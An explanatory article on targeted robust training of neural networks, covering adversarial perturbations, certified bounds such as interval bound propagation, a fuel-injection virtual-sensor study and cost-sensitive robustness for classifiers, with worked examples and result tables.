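# Targeted robust training: trading accuracy against robustness on a chosen range

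## Robust losses, certified bounds and the question of coverage

Targeted robust training fits a machine-learning model so that its predictions withstand small changes to the input in one chosen part of the data, and fits the rest in the ordinary way. Wong, Schneider and colleagues introduced the name in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020). The method is a restricted form of robust training, which grew out of the discovery in the 2010s that accurate neural networks can fail on inputs almost identical to ones they handle correctly. Robust training reduces such failures but usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which is the reason for asking how much of the data needs the protection.

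### Standard loss and robust loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters θ that turns an input x into an output f(x). In regression, the output is a quantity, such as a volume of fuel, and a common measure of error is the squared difference between the output and the recorded value y. In classification, the output is a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The usual error measure is cross-entropy, which grows as the score of the correct class falls relative to the others. The standard loss is the average error over the training examples as recorded, and ordinary training adjusts θ in small steps to lower it. Clean error and clean accuracy are the trained model's error and accuracy on unaltered test data.

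Low clean error is weak evidence that a network will handle inputs close to the test data correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with a small change, chosen to be as harmful as possible, that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020), in *PaRoT*, produced one for a traffic-light detector by making a barely visible change to a street image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) offers a tentative explanation of how a network can generalise well and still fail in this way. It suggests that such inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test case. If that is right, collecting more test data of the same kind will not expose the problem.

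Robust training therefore starts from a precise statement of which changes the model must withstand. The perturbation set B(x) contains every altered version of the input x that counts, for example all sensor readings within 1% of the recorded one. For images, researchers most often allow each pixel to move by at most a fixed amount ε, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The robust loss replaces the error at the recorded input with the error at the worst point of the perturbation set, and training becomes a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

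$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here L is the error measure and n the number of training examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formulation the common frame for attacks and defences, and traced it back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions from 1939 onwards. The formulation is attractive because a small robust loss rules out every damaging perturbation in the set, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one.

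Computing the inner maximum exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time. Training requires this value repeatedly for every example, so developers use an estimate that lies either below or above the true maximum.

### Attacks and the worst case from below

An attack searches the perturbation set for a point where the loss is high. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the set. At each step, it uses the gradient to move every coordinate a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, then projects the result back into the set if it has left. After some number of steps it stops, and it may restart from another random point. In adversarial training, the developer runs this search on each batch of examples and updates the parameters on the points it returns.

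A very small network shows what can go wrong. It has one input x and two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first neuron computes ReLU(2x), the second computes ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output is the first minus the second. At the recorded input x = 0.5, the output is 1. Suppose the correct value is also 1, so the standard loss is zero, and the input may move by 0.1 in either direction. The output falls to 0.8 at x = 0.4 and rises to 1.1 at x = 0.6. The true worst squared error is therefore 0.04, at x = 0.4.

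A PGD search starts at 0.55 with a step of 0.02. The output there is 1.05, slightly too high, so the loss rises as x increases. The search moves to 0.57 and 0.59, then stops at the edge, 0.60, where the squared error is 0.01, a quarter of the true maximum. If it had started below 0.5, it would have moved to the other end and found the true maximum. Every loss that an attack finds occurs at a point inside the perturbation set, so its estimate of the worst-case loss can never be too high, but it can be too low because the attack may miss a worse point.

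Attacks also miss adversarial examples at realistic scale. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against perturbations of ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and a single start, but 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a sharper case in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. PGD with 200 steps and 10 starts found no perturbation that changed a network's prediction for an image of an eight, but exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found one that the network classified as a two.

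### Certified bounds and the worst case from above

A certified bound is a proven limit on how far the output can move within the perturbation set. The simplest way to obtain one is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes an interval of inputs through the network instead of a single input. A layer that multiplies by weights W and adds b turns an interval with centre μ and half-width r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, IBP applies the function to the two ends of the interval.

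In the small network the input interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.1. The calculation takes three steps:

| Step | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| After ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Output (first minus second) | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 at the lowest | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 at the highest |

IBP thus proves that the output stays between 0.7 and 1.2. The true range is 0.8 to 1.1, so the bound is sound but loose. It is loose because IBP treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. An output of 0.7 would need the first neuron at 0.8, which happens only at x = 0.4, and the second at 0.1, which happens only at x = 0.6. For a regression model, the robust loss is computed from whichever end of the interval is farther from the correct value. Here that is 0.7, which gives a certified squared error of 0.09. The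 true worst case is 0.04, and the unlucky attack found an error of 0.01.

For a classifier, the calculation gives an interval for each class score. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction. Gowal and colleagues compute the training loss from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the others.

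A dual bound is tighter because it keeps some of the dependence between neurons that IBP discards. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive in a triangle, which turns the worst-case search into a linear program. They then bound the answer through the program's dual, using one backward pass through a modified network. On the small network their method gives 0.8 to 1.15. An exact check closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, attach a yes-or-no variable to each ReLU whose input can take either sign and give the problem to a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which returns 0.8 to 1.1 for the small network. For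 one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found that exactly 4.38% of test images have adversarial examples.

Exact verification is slow because, in the worst case, the solver has to work through every combination of cases. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, needed 1,311 hours of verification for the networks they selected from one training method on one image benchmark. Exact checks are therefore mostly used on finished models. Certified training, which minimises a robust loss computed from certified bounds, needs a faster method. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the data for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for a later version of the dual method.

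*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, describes IBP as the more general technique, but convex relaxations, the family that includes the triangle, as typically giving tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) nevertheless places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. Even the loosest bound can produce good certificates, partly because the network changes during training until the bound fits it. For an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues found that IBP alone limited the worst-case error rate to 8.21%, while a check based on MILP, which needs far more computation, gave 8.05%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the two figures at ε = 2/255 were 55.88% and 49.98%.

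Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly, with a proof that it still does so under every perturbation in the set. An input without a proof may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose to certify it. Each certificate covers only the area around the checked input, so a new input needs its own check.

### The cost in clean error

The results from Wong and Kolter and from Gowal and colleagues include both estimates and the accuracy lost in exchange for robustness. The ImageNet rows are for photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

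| Data and perturbation | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified limit on error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% | Wong and Kolter |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Certified (dual) | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% | Wong and Kolter |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ε = 0.1 | Standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% | Wong and Kolter |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ε = 0.1 | Certified (dual) | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% | Wong and Kolter |
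| ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Standard | 48.84% | 100% | none | Gowal and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 51.52% | 70.03% | none | Gowal and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Certified (IBP) | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% | Gowal and colleagues |

The true worst-case error of the certified MNIST network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, a range narrow enough to be useful. For the network with standard training, the certified upper bound is 100%, which is uninformative, so a developer who wants a usable certificate generally has to train the network for it.

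Clean error rises in every robust row, by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by 35 points for IBP on ImageNet. Adversarial training tends to reduce clean accuracy less than certified training does. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy, as when Goodfellow and colleagues lowered the test error of an MNIST network by training it on adversarial examples.

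Later methods still trade clean accuracy for robustness. Among the certified CIFAR-10 models that Kaulen and colleagues list at ε = 2/255, the highest clean accuracy is 81.96%, and that model's certified accuracy is 64.11%. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy is around 55% and certified accuracy around 35%. These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues, like much of the field, chose their training settings on the test set. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate validation data, the results were almost always worse.

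### Where to require robustness

A robust loss depends on the perturbation set, which defines how far an input may move, and on the examples included in the sum, which define the inputs around which the model's predictions should stay stable. Researchers usually sum over all the training data, but this is not mathematically necessary. Targeted robust training keeps the standard loss on all the data and applies the robust loss only to a target range, which may be a part of the inputs, outputs or possible errors.

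Wong and colleagues require robustness where failure would do the most harm, so that a model with limited accuracy to give up does so for the predictions that matter. A safety engineer may reply that robustness must hold throughout the operating domain, the full set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, because the system will also have to run in any region the developer left out. Others would keep the requirement everywhere and use better training to reduce the loss of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did this when they retuned plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, raising clean accuracy from 48.94% to 52.59% with certified accuracy almost unchanged at about 35%.

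## The case for protecting one output range: a fuel-injection sensor

A virtual sensor is a model that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch trained a neural network to estimate how much fuel enters a vehicle's engine during a time interval. The network receives a time series from one sensor and a single reading from a second, whose value stays nearly constant over the interval. Accurate estimates improve fuel efficiency and engine safety, but both sensors are noisy.

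Wong and colleagues say that performance at high fuel quantities typically matters more in this application than performance at low ones. They place the important range at 0.6 to 1.0, on a scale where the largest quantity is 1. They don't give a physical reason for this priority or estimate how serious an error would be at either end, so the case for targeting starts from an engineering judgement. The experiment takes that judgement as given and tests whether a network can have strong guarantees in the upper range without the loss of accuracy that robust training usually brings.

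Wong and colleagues accept that a fuel sensor might never face an attack. They want to use the worst case over the perturbation set as a performance specification for how wrong the estimate can be under any noise up to a given level.

### Data, network and noise

There are 20,000 training points and 1,000 test points, with all inputs and outputs scaled between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, because an engine controller can run only a small model. Wong and colleagues chose the perturbation set to match the noise they observed in the sensors. Each reading in the time series may change by up to 1%, and the reading from the second sensor by up to 0.1%, as long as the altered values stay between 0 and 1.

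Wong and colleagues measure performance by mean relative error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true quantity, as a fraction of the true quantity, averaged over the test points. For example, an estimate of 0.77 for a true quantity of 0.70 has a relative error of 10%. The network with standard training had an error of 6.61% on clean inputs. When they drew random noise from the perturbation set 1,000 times, the average error rose only to 8.76%. A ten-step PGD attack raised the error to 43.88%.

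The large gap between random and worst-case noise probably arises because random errors in separate readings partly cancel, whereas an attack moves every reading in the most harmful direction. A sensor that drifts or always reads slightly high would fall between the two, since its errors share a direction. The value of a worst-case specification therefore depends on the kind of noise the engine produces. Wong and colleagues report the size of the noise but not whether its errors tend to share a direction.

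### Robust mean squared error

Wong and colleagues adapted the dual bound from classification to regression to train against the worst case. For a network with a single output, the method computes an upper bound J(x; c) on c · f(z) over all z in the perturbation set B(x). Setting c = 1 gives an upper bound on the output, u = J(x; 1). With c = −1, the method bounds −f(z) from above, so the output is at least l = −J(x; −1).

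The squared error (t − y)², seen as a function of the output t, is a parabola with its lowest point at the true value y. It rises as t moves away from y in either direction, so its highest value on the interval from l to u must lie at one of the two ends:

$$\max_{z \in B(x)} \big(f(z) - y\big)^2 \ \le\ \max\big((l-y)^2,\ (u-y)^2\big)$$

The average of the right-hand side over the examples is the robust mean squared error.

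Suppose the true quantity is 0.70, the network's estimate from the recorded readings is 0.72, and the bounds are l = 0.65 and u = 0.80. The standard squared error is (0.72 − 0.70)² = 0.0004. The squared errors at the two bounds are (0.65 − 0.70)² = 0.0025 and (0.80 − 0.70)² = 0.01. The robust squared error is the larger of these, 0.01, which is 25 times the standard one. The relative error is 2.9% for the clean estimate and 14.3% in the worst case.

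The loss uses only the bound farther from the true value, so a training step on this example lowers the upper bound. Once the upper bound falls below 0.75, the lower bound is farther from 0.70 and training begins to raise it instead. The loss reaches zero only if both bounds equal the true value, so it penalises an inaccurate estimate as well as an unstable one.

### The targeted loss

Training on the robust mean squared error alone protects the whole output scale. To concentrate the protection, Wong and colleagues minimise a weighted sum:

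$$\ell_{\text{tar}} = \lambda\,\ell\big(f(X), Y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}\big(f(X_{\text{tar}}), Y_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary mean squared error over all inputs X and their true quantities Y. The second is the robust mean squared error over examples whose true quantity lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Wong and colleagues set the balance weight λ to 0.8, so the robust term has a weight of 0.2. An example with a true quantity of 0.30 contributes only to the first term, while one with 0.70 contributes to both.

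Robustness is still a large part of the training at a weight of 0.2, because worst-case errors are much larger than clean ones. With the values from the example above, the total is 0.8 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00232, and the robust term accounts for 86% of it.

Wong and colleagues keep the low quantities in the training data even when accuracy matters mainly at high ones, because, they argue, the network needs the full range to generalise well to the test set. The virtual sensor also has to produce an estimate whenever the engine runs, including at low quantities, where it would have to extrapolate if it had been trained without low-range examples. Wong and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on the upper range alone, so the size of the benefit from including the low range is unknown.

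### Results across the output scale

Wong and colleagues compared four networks. The first had standard training, and the second had noise augmentation, which adds random noise from the perturbation set to the training inputs. The third minimised only the robust mean squared error, on all the data, and the fourth minimised the targeted loss. A MILP solver then found the exact worst case within the perturbation set for each test input, taking 15 to 20 minutes per network for the whole test set. The table gives mean relative errors in per cent, with the test points grouped by true quantity.

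| Training | Measure | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 and above | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean error | 15.96 | 8.17 | 4.52 | 2.87 | 2.53 | 6.61 |
| Standard | MILP bound | 125.43 | 48.39 | 28.89 | 19.82 | 15.14 | 45.63 |
| Noise augmentation | Clean error | 15.63 | 8.64 | 5.00 | 2.93 | 2.61 | 6.79 |
| Noise augmentation | MILP bound | 91.05 | 37.36 | 23.98 | 16.53 | 12.90 | 35.07 |
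| Robust on all data | Clean error | 19.79 | 11.45 | 9.50 | 7.32 | 6.76 | 10.78 |
| Robust on all data | MILP bound | 34.52 | 17.12 | 13.46 | 10.41 | 9.05 | 16.51 |
| Targeted | Clean error | 14.33 | 7.31 | 5.71 | 3.24 | 2.78 | 6.53 |
| Targeted | MILP bound | 107.48 | 37.16 | 20.91 | 11.97 | 9.03 | 35.55 |

Over the whole target range, the targeted network has a clean error of about 3% and a worst-case error bound of 10.69%, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for the standard network. The fully robust network has a clean error of about 7.1% and a bound of about 9.8% when its two upper bands are combined. Targeting gives roughly nine-tenths of the fully robust network's reduction in the bound, with less than a tenth of its added clean error. This is the study's best evidence for concentrating robustness on one range.

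Below the target range, the targeted network is less robust than one trained with full robust training. Its bound in the lowest band is 107.48%, compared with 34.52% under full robust training, so noise within the assumed limits can make the targeted network's estimate wrong by more than the true quantity. Over all test points, the bound is 35.55% for the targeted network and 16.51% under full robust training.

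However, the targeted network's bound is lower than the standard network's in every band, including the three that the robust loss never covers. One plausible reason is that the same 32 hidden units produce the outputs for all quantities, so weights that reduce sensitivity to noise at high quantities also reduce it at low ones.

Noise augmentation brings the overall bound to 35.07%, slightly below the targeted network's, and needs no certified bounds during training. It also does better in the lowest band. The targeted network does better in the two upper bands, where its developers wanted the advantage, with bounds of 11.97% and 9.03% against 16.53% and 12.90% for noise augmentation. The overall bound alone would give an engineer no reason to prefer the more complicated targeted method.

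Relative error makes the lowest band look worse than an absolute measure would. An error of 0.1 is 100% of a true quantity of 0.1 but only 11% of a true quantity of 0.9. Multiplying each bound by the midpoint of its band gives a rough absolute figure. For the targeted network, this is about 0.11 in each of the three lower bands and 0.08 in the two upper ones. The unprotected range is therefore only moderately worse than the protected one if harm depends on the absolute error in the fuel estimate, but much worse if it depends on the relative error. Wong and colleagues do not say which matters for the engine.

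Another difficulty for targeting, whichever measure is used, is that full robust training reduces worst-case error much less in the target range than at the bottom of the scale, for a similar rise in clean error. In the lowest band, it lowers the bound on worst-case error by 91 points compared with standard training and raises clean error by 3.8 points, a reduction of about 24 points for each point of clean error. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the target range, it lowers the bound by 9.4 points and raises clean error by 4.5, a reduction of about two points for each point of clean error. These figures all come from one network, so they don't show how much clean error would rise if each band were protected separately, but they suggest that robustness adds the least clean error in the range that the targeted loss leaves unprotected. The case for targeting the upper range therefore has to be that errors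 there matter more.

Under random noise, the targeted network has an average error of 8.21%, compared with 10.89% for the fully robust network, 8.76% for the standard one and 7.86% for the one with noise augmentation. Full robust training improves on standard training under this noise only in the lowest band. An engineer who expects independent random errors would lose accuracy by choosing full robust training, and would probably find noise augmentation sufficient.

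### An average of worst cases

Wong and colleagues describe the result for the target range as a guarantee of "at most 10.69% worst-case relative error". For each test input, the solver finds the largest relative error that any allowed perturbation can cause, and 10.69% is the mean of these values. The error on a single input can therefore be larger, although the wording suggests a limit that applies to every input.

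The figures for the two upper bands confirm this. If 56.4% of the test points in the target range lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and the other 43.6% between 0.8 and 1.0, the mean for the targeted network is

$$0.564 \times 11.97\% + 0.436 \times 9.03\% = 10.69\%$$

The same shares turn the standard network's 19.82% and 15.14% into 17.78%, exactly the figure that Wong and colleagues report for it.

Worst-case errors within the range can exceed 10.69%. They average 11.97% between 0.6 and 0.8, so at least one test input there has a worst-case error of 11.97% or more. Because the MILP results are exact rather than loose bounds, noise within the assumed limits can produce an error that large for that input.

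An average also gives little indication of how bad the worst input is. If nine inputs had a worst case of 8% and a tenth had one of 34.9%, the mean would still be 10.69%. An engineer who must guarantee a ceiling on the error would need the largest worst case among the inputs. If the requirement is looser, the share of inputs whose worst case stays within a tolerance would be enough. Wong and colleagues could get both numbers from the solver's results for individual inputs, but they publish neither. Their plots of individual test points mark the allowable relative error but show only the errors on unperturbed readings.

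### Limits of the experiment

The fully robust network applies the robust loss to all the data and has no standard term (λ = 0). Because it differs from the targeted network in both ways, it is hard to say what restricting the robust loss to a range achieved. The comparison lacks a network with λ = 0.8 and the robust loss on all the data. If its clean error were close to 6.5%, most of the recovered accuracy would be due to the standard term, and little to leaving out the low quantities. Gowal and colleagues had already trained classifiers with a mixture of standard and robust losses, so this comparison would have required no new method.

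Wong and colleagues report a single value of λ, 0.8, and do not explain how they chose it. Without results for other values, readers cannot tell whether a slightly different one would have given a better bound for the same clean error. The study describes no separate validation data, so it is unclear whether the test set influenced the choice.

The paper also reports no repeated runs with different random starting weights. Chance could easily account for small differences, such as the 0.08 points between the targeted network's overall clean error of 6.53% and the standard network's 6.61%. The fall in the bound from 17.78% to 10.69% is much larger and less likely to be an accident of one run. All the results come from one sensor system and one very small network, so they cannot show whether the same trade-off would be possible with a larger model or a task with a less orderly relation between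 inputs and outputs.

### Later certified training for regression

Two searches of the arXiv preprint server found no later study that uses this targeted loss, though they could have missed work published elsewhere. Research on virtual sensors has continued. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for robustness when sensors fail. Researchers also still use certified bounds to train models with numerical outputs. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds IBP bounds to the training loss as a penalty, and computes them over the network's whole input domain instead of a small neighbourhood of each example.

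The closest later experiment concerns a self-driving car. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained a network to predict a steering angle from a road image and to keep its prediction stable when the image rotates by up to 2° in either direction. Their loss combines a standard and a robust term on every training example, with no target range:

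$$\kappa\,(f(x_\theta) - y)^2 + (1-\kappa)\,\frac{(l-y)^2 + (u-y)^2}{2}$$

Here κ has the same role as λ, and x_θ is the image after a random rotation within the permitted range. IBP gives the bounds l and u for a small interval of angles around that rotation. The small interval keeps the bounds tight, and drawing a new angle for each batch covers the full range over training.

Wong and colleagues use the squared error at the farther end of the interval, while Yang and colleagues average the squared errors at both ends. In the earlier example with bounds of 0.65 and 0.80, the average is 0.00625 instead of 0.01. The average can understate the worst case by up to half, but it rewards improving both bounds at every training step.

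| Training | Clean error | Certified error | Mean width of certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Standard with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

With standard training, the certified interval is 180° wide and covers every possible steering angle, so the certificate is worthless. Certified training narrows the interval to 5.43° and also lowers clean error. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower error to reduced overfitting, which is fitting quirks of the training data that do not recur. Dropout, which prevents overfitting by switching off random units during training, gives a still lower clean error, so part of certified training's improvement reflects a weak baseline. Its clean error is about half a degree higher than dropout's. On this task, a developer could protect the whole output range with a modest loss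 of accuracy and would have less to gain from targeting.

The certified error of 8.05° is also an average, but a less strict one than in the fuel study. Yang and colleagues compute the mean error at the lower bounds and the mean error at the upper bounds, then report the larger mean. If the lower and upper bounds are 2° and 10° from the true angle for one image, and 10° and 2° for another, both means are 6°. The reported error is then 6°, even though the certified worst case for each image is 10°.

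A method from 2024 penalises the size of the output range directly. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, enclose all possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments around a centre. Like the dual bound, a zonotope gives tighter limits than IBP. The loss is

$$(1-\tau)\,L(y, c) + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \mathcal{Y} \rVert_F$$

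where L is the standard error at the centre c of the enclosure, ε is the size of the permitted perturbation, τ is the weight on robustness, and the last factor measures the size of the enclosure 𝒴. If the enclosure were the interval from 0.65 to 0.80, the standard part would use its centre, 0.725, and the size part would push the ends together wherever the true quantity lay. In the robust mean squared error, by contrast, the pressure on the bounds depends on their distance from the true quantity.

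The size term does not require classes, so the loss could work for a virtual sensor, but Koller and colleagues tested it only on image classification. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it gave a clean accuracy of 98.76% and a certified accuracy of 95.89% with a fast check, against 97.76% and 95.58% for IBP training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, its clean accuracy was again higher, but its certified accuracy was 39.60% against 46.93% for IBP. These mixed results give little basis for predicting how it would perform on fuel quantities.

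Certification of regression models remains less explored than certification of classifiers, according to Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*. They do not change the training at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, replaces the output of a finished network by its average over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. The average changes more slowly than the original output, which makes it possible to calculate how large a perturbation it can withstand. In the simplest version, the averaged output moves by less than a tolerance t for every perturbation shorter than

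$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{t^2}{C}\right)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and C is the variance of the network's outputs under that noise. With σ = 0.05, C = 0.0004 and t = 0.04, the radius R is about 0.063. A tighter version also uses the gradient of the averaged output. In practice the variance and gradient are estimates from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

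Wong and colleagues fix the noise and calculate the possible error, while Zhang and Frank fix how far the prediction may move and calculate how much noise is safe. Zhang and Frank's certificate measures movement from the model's own prediction because the true value isn't available when the sensor is in use. The certificate therefore doesn't measure accuracy. For example, with a tolerance of 0.04, a smoothed fuel sensor that predicts 0.90 for a true quantity of 0.70 could be certified as long as its estimate stayed between 0.86 and 0.94.

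## The case for protecting against the costliest errors in classification

The fuel sensor's developers protected the quantities at which they expected errors to do the most harm. A classifier's outputs don't lie on a scale like this, but some of its errors also do more harm than others, so a developer can aim the robust loss at those errors. If a malware detector labels a malicious program harmless, the program runs, whereas the opposite mistake blocks the user from a harmless program.

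In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) argue that robust training should reflect how much harm each error does. Earlier methods tried to stop inputs of any class from being misclassified as any other. Zhang and Evans object that this uses much of a network's limited capacity to prevent errors that no attacker would want to cause. They also think the goal is unrealistic, because robustness against every error would require a nearly perfect classifier.

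The case for targeting requires only that one kind of error does much more damage than another. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that in many applications attackers try to cause only one kind of error. They say that a spammer tries to make spam look legitimate and never the reverse, and they see the same pattern in fraud detection, hate speech removal and the filtering of insurance claims. "Never" is too strong, since someone who wanted operators to distrust a spam filter could flood it with harmless messages altered to trigger it.

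### The cost matrix

A cost matrix C has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The entry C_jk is the harm done if an attacker alters an input of class j so that the model assigns it to class k. An entry of zero means the developer does not mind that error. Ones and zeros are enough to select which errors count, while other values can also rank them by harm.

Zhang and Evans obtain their certificates from Wong and Kolter's dual bound. For an input x of class j, the bound gives a margin m_jk(x), a proven minimum for the score of class j minus the score of class k over the whole perturbation set. If the margin is positive, no permitted perturbation can raise the score of k above that of j. Overall robustness requires a positive margin over every wrong class, whereas cost-sensitive robustness requires one only over the classes that are costly to confuse with j. The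 cost-sensitive robust error is the share of inputs that lack the cost-sensitive certificate, among inputs from classes with at least one costly error.

For a worked example, suppose a detector sorts programs into ransomware, which locks a user's files and demands payment, adware, which shows unwanted advertising, and harmless programs. Four test programs have these margins:

| Program | True class | Margin over ransomware | Margin over adware | Margin over harmless |
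|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ransomware | – | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | Ransomware | – | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | Adware | −0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| D | Harmless | −0.3 | 0.2 | – |

Each program has a negative margin, so the overall robust error is 100%. If the developer cares only whether a malicious program can pass as harmless, program D is excluded because it is harmless. Among A, B and C, only B lacks a positive margin over the harmless class, so the cost-sensitive robust error is one in three.

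The developer may also want to give the errors different costs, such as 10 for calling ransomware harmless, 2 for calling adware harmless and 1 for calling ransomware adware. Zhang and Evans then use the robust cost, which is the total cost of all the errors that the bound fails to rule out, divided by the number of inputs that count. Program A adds 1, B adds 10 and C adds nothing, so the robust cost is 11/3, or about 3.7. This measure can exceed the cost of any real attack. A ransomware program with negative margins over both other classes would add 11, but each altered copy gets only one label, so its cost is at most 10.

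### Training against the costly errors

The training objective adds a certified, cost-weighted term to the standard loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{j}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in\Omega_j} C_{jk}\,e^{-m_{jk}(x_i)}\Big)$$

Ω_j is the set of wrong classes that carry a cost when the true class is j, and N_j is the number of training examples in class j. The sum over j covers only classes with at least one costly error. The objective has the same structure as the targeted loss for the fuel sensor, and dividing it by 1 + α gives the standard loss a balance weight of λ = 1/(1 + α). Each class contributes an average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

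For Program A, the costs change which margin training mainly raises. If every cost were 1, the sum inside the logarithm would contain e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 for adware and e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61 for harmless, and training would mainly raise the negative margin over adware. With the graded costs, the terms become 1.22 and 6.07, so training puts about five times as much weight on raising the margin over harmless as on raising the margin over adware, even though the margin over harmless is already positive.

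Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST with ε = 0.2 and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Neither dataset has natural security costs, so they invented tasks and trained a separate network for each. They held back a fifth of the training data to choose α. Among networks with clean error below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10, they chose the value that gave the lowest cost-sensitive robust error. For comparison, they also robustly trained one network on each dataset, weighting all errors equally. These networks had clean errors of 3.39% on MNIST and 31.80% on CIFAR-10.

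| Data | Protected errors | Robust error, all errors equal | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| MNIST | 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.37% |
| MNIST | Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.29% |
| MNIST | Odd digits read as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
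| CIFAR-10 | Dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals read as vehicles | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vehicles read as animals | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

The robust error in each row counts only the protected errors. It falls in every task, usually by more when the matrix selects fewer errors. Protecting the single pair of 4 and 9 removes about 90% of the robust error, while protecting all five odd digits removes 31%. This fits the claim that a network has limited capacity for robustness and benefits from using it on fewer errors. Robust cost also fell when costs were graded, from 2.245 to 0.947 in a task loosely modelled on cheque forgery, where reading a digit as a larger one costs the square of the difference.

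Clean error hardly changes on MNIST, partly because the selection rule rejects any network above the cap. On CIFAR-10, clean error falls in every task, by up to seven percentage points. However, the network that treats all errors equally has no standard loss in its objective, so the comparison has the same flaw as the one for the fuel sensor.

In another experiment, which includes networks without robust training, the penalty for reading a digit as a larger one is again the square of the difference, and the penalty for reading it as a smaller one is 0.1.

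| Training | Clean error | Average cost of clean errors | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Standard, weighted by cost | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, all errors equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
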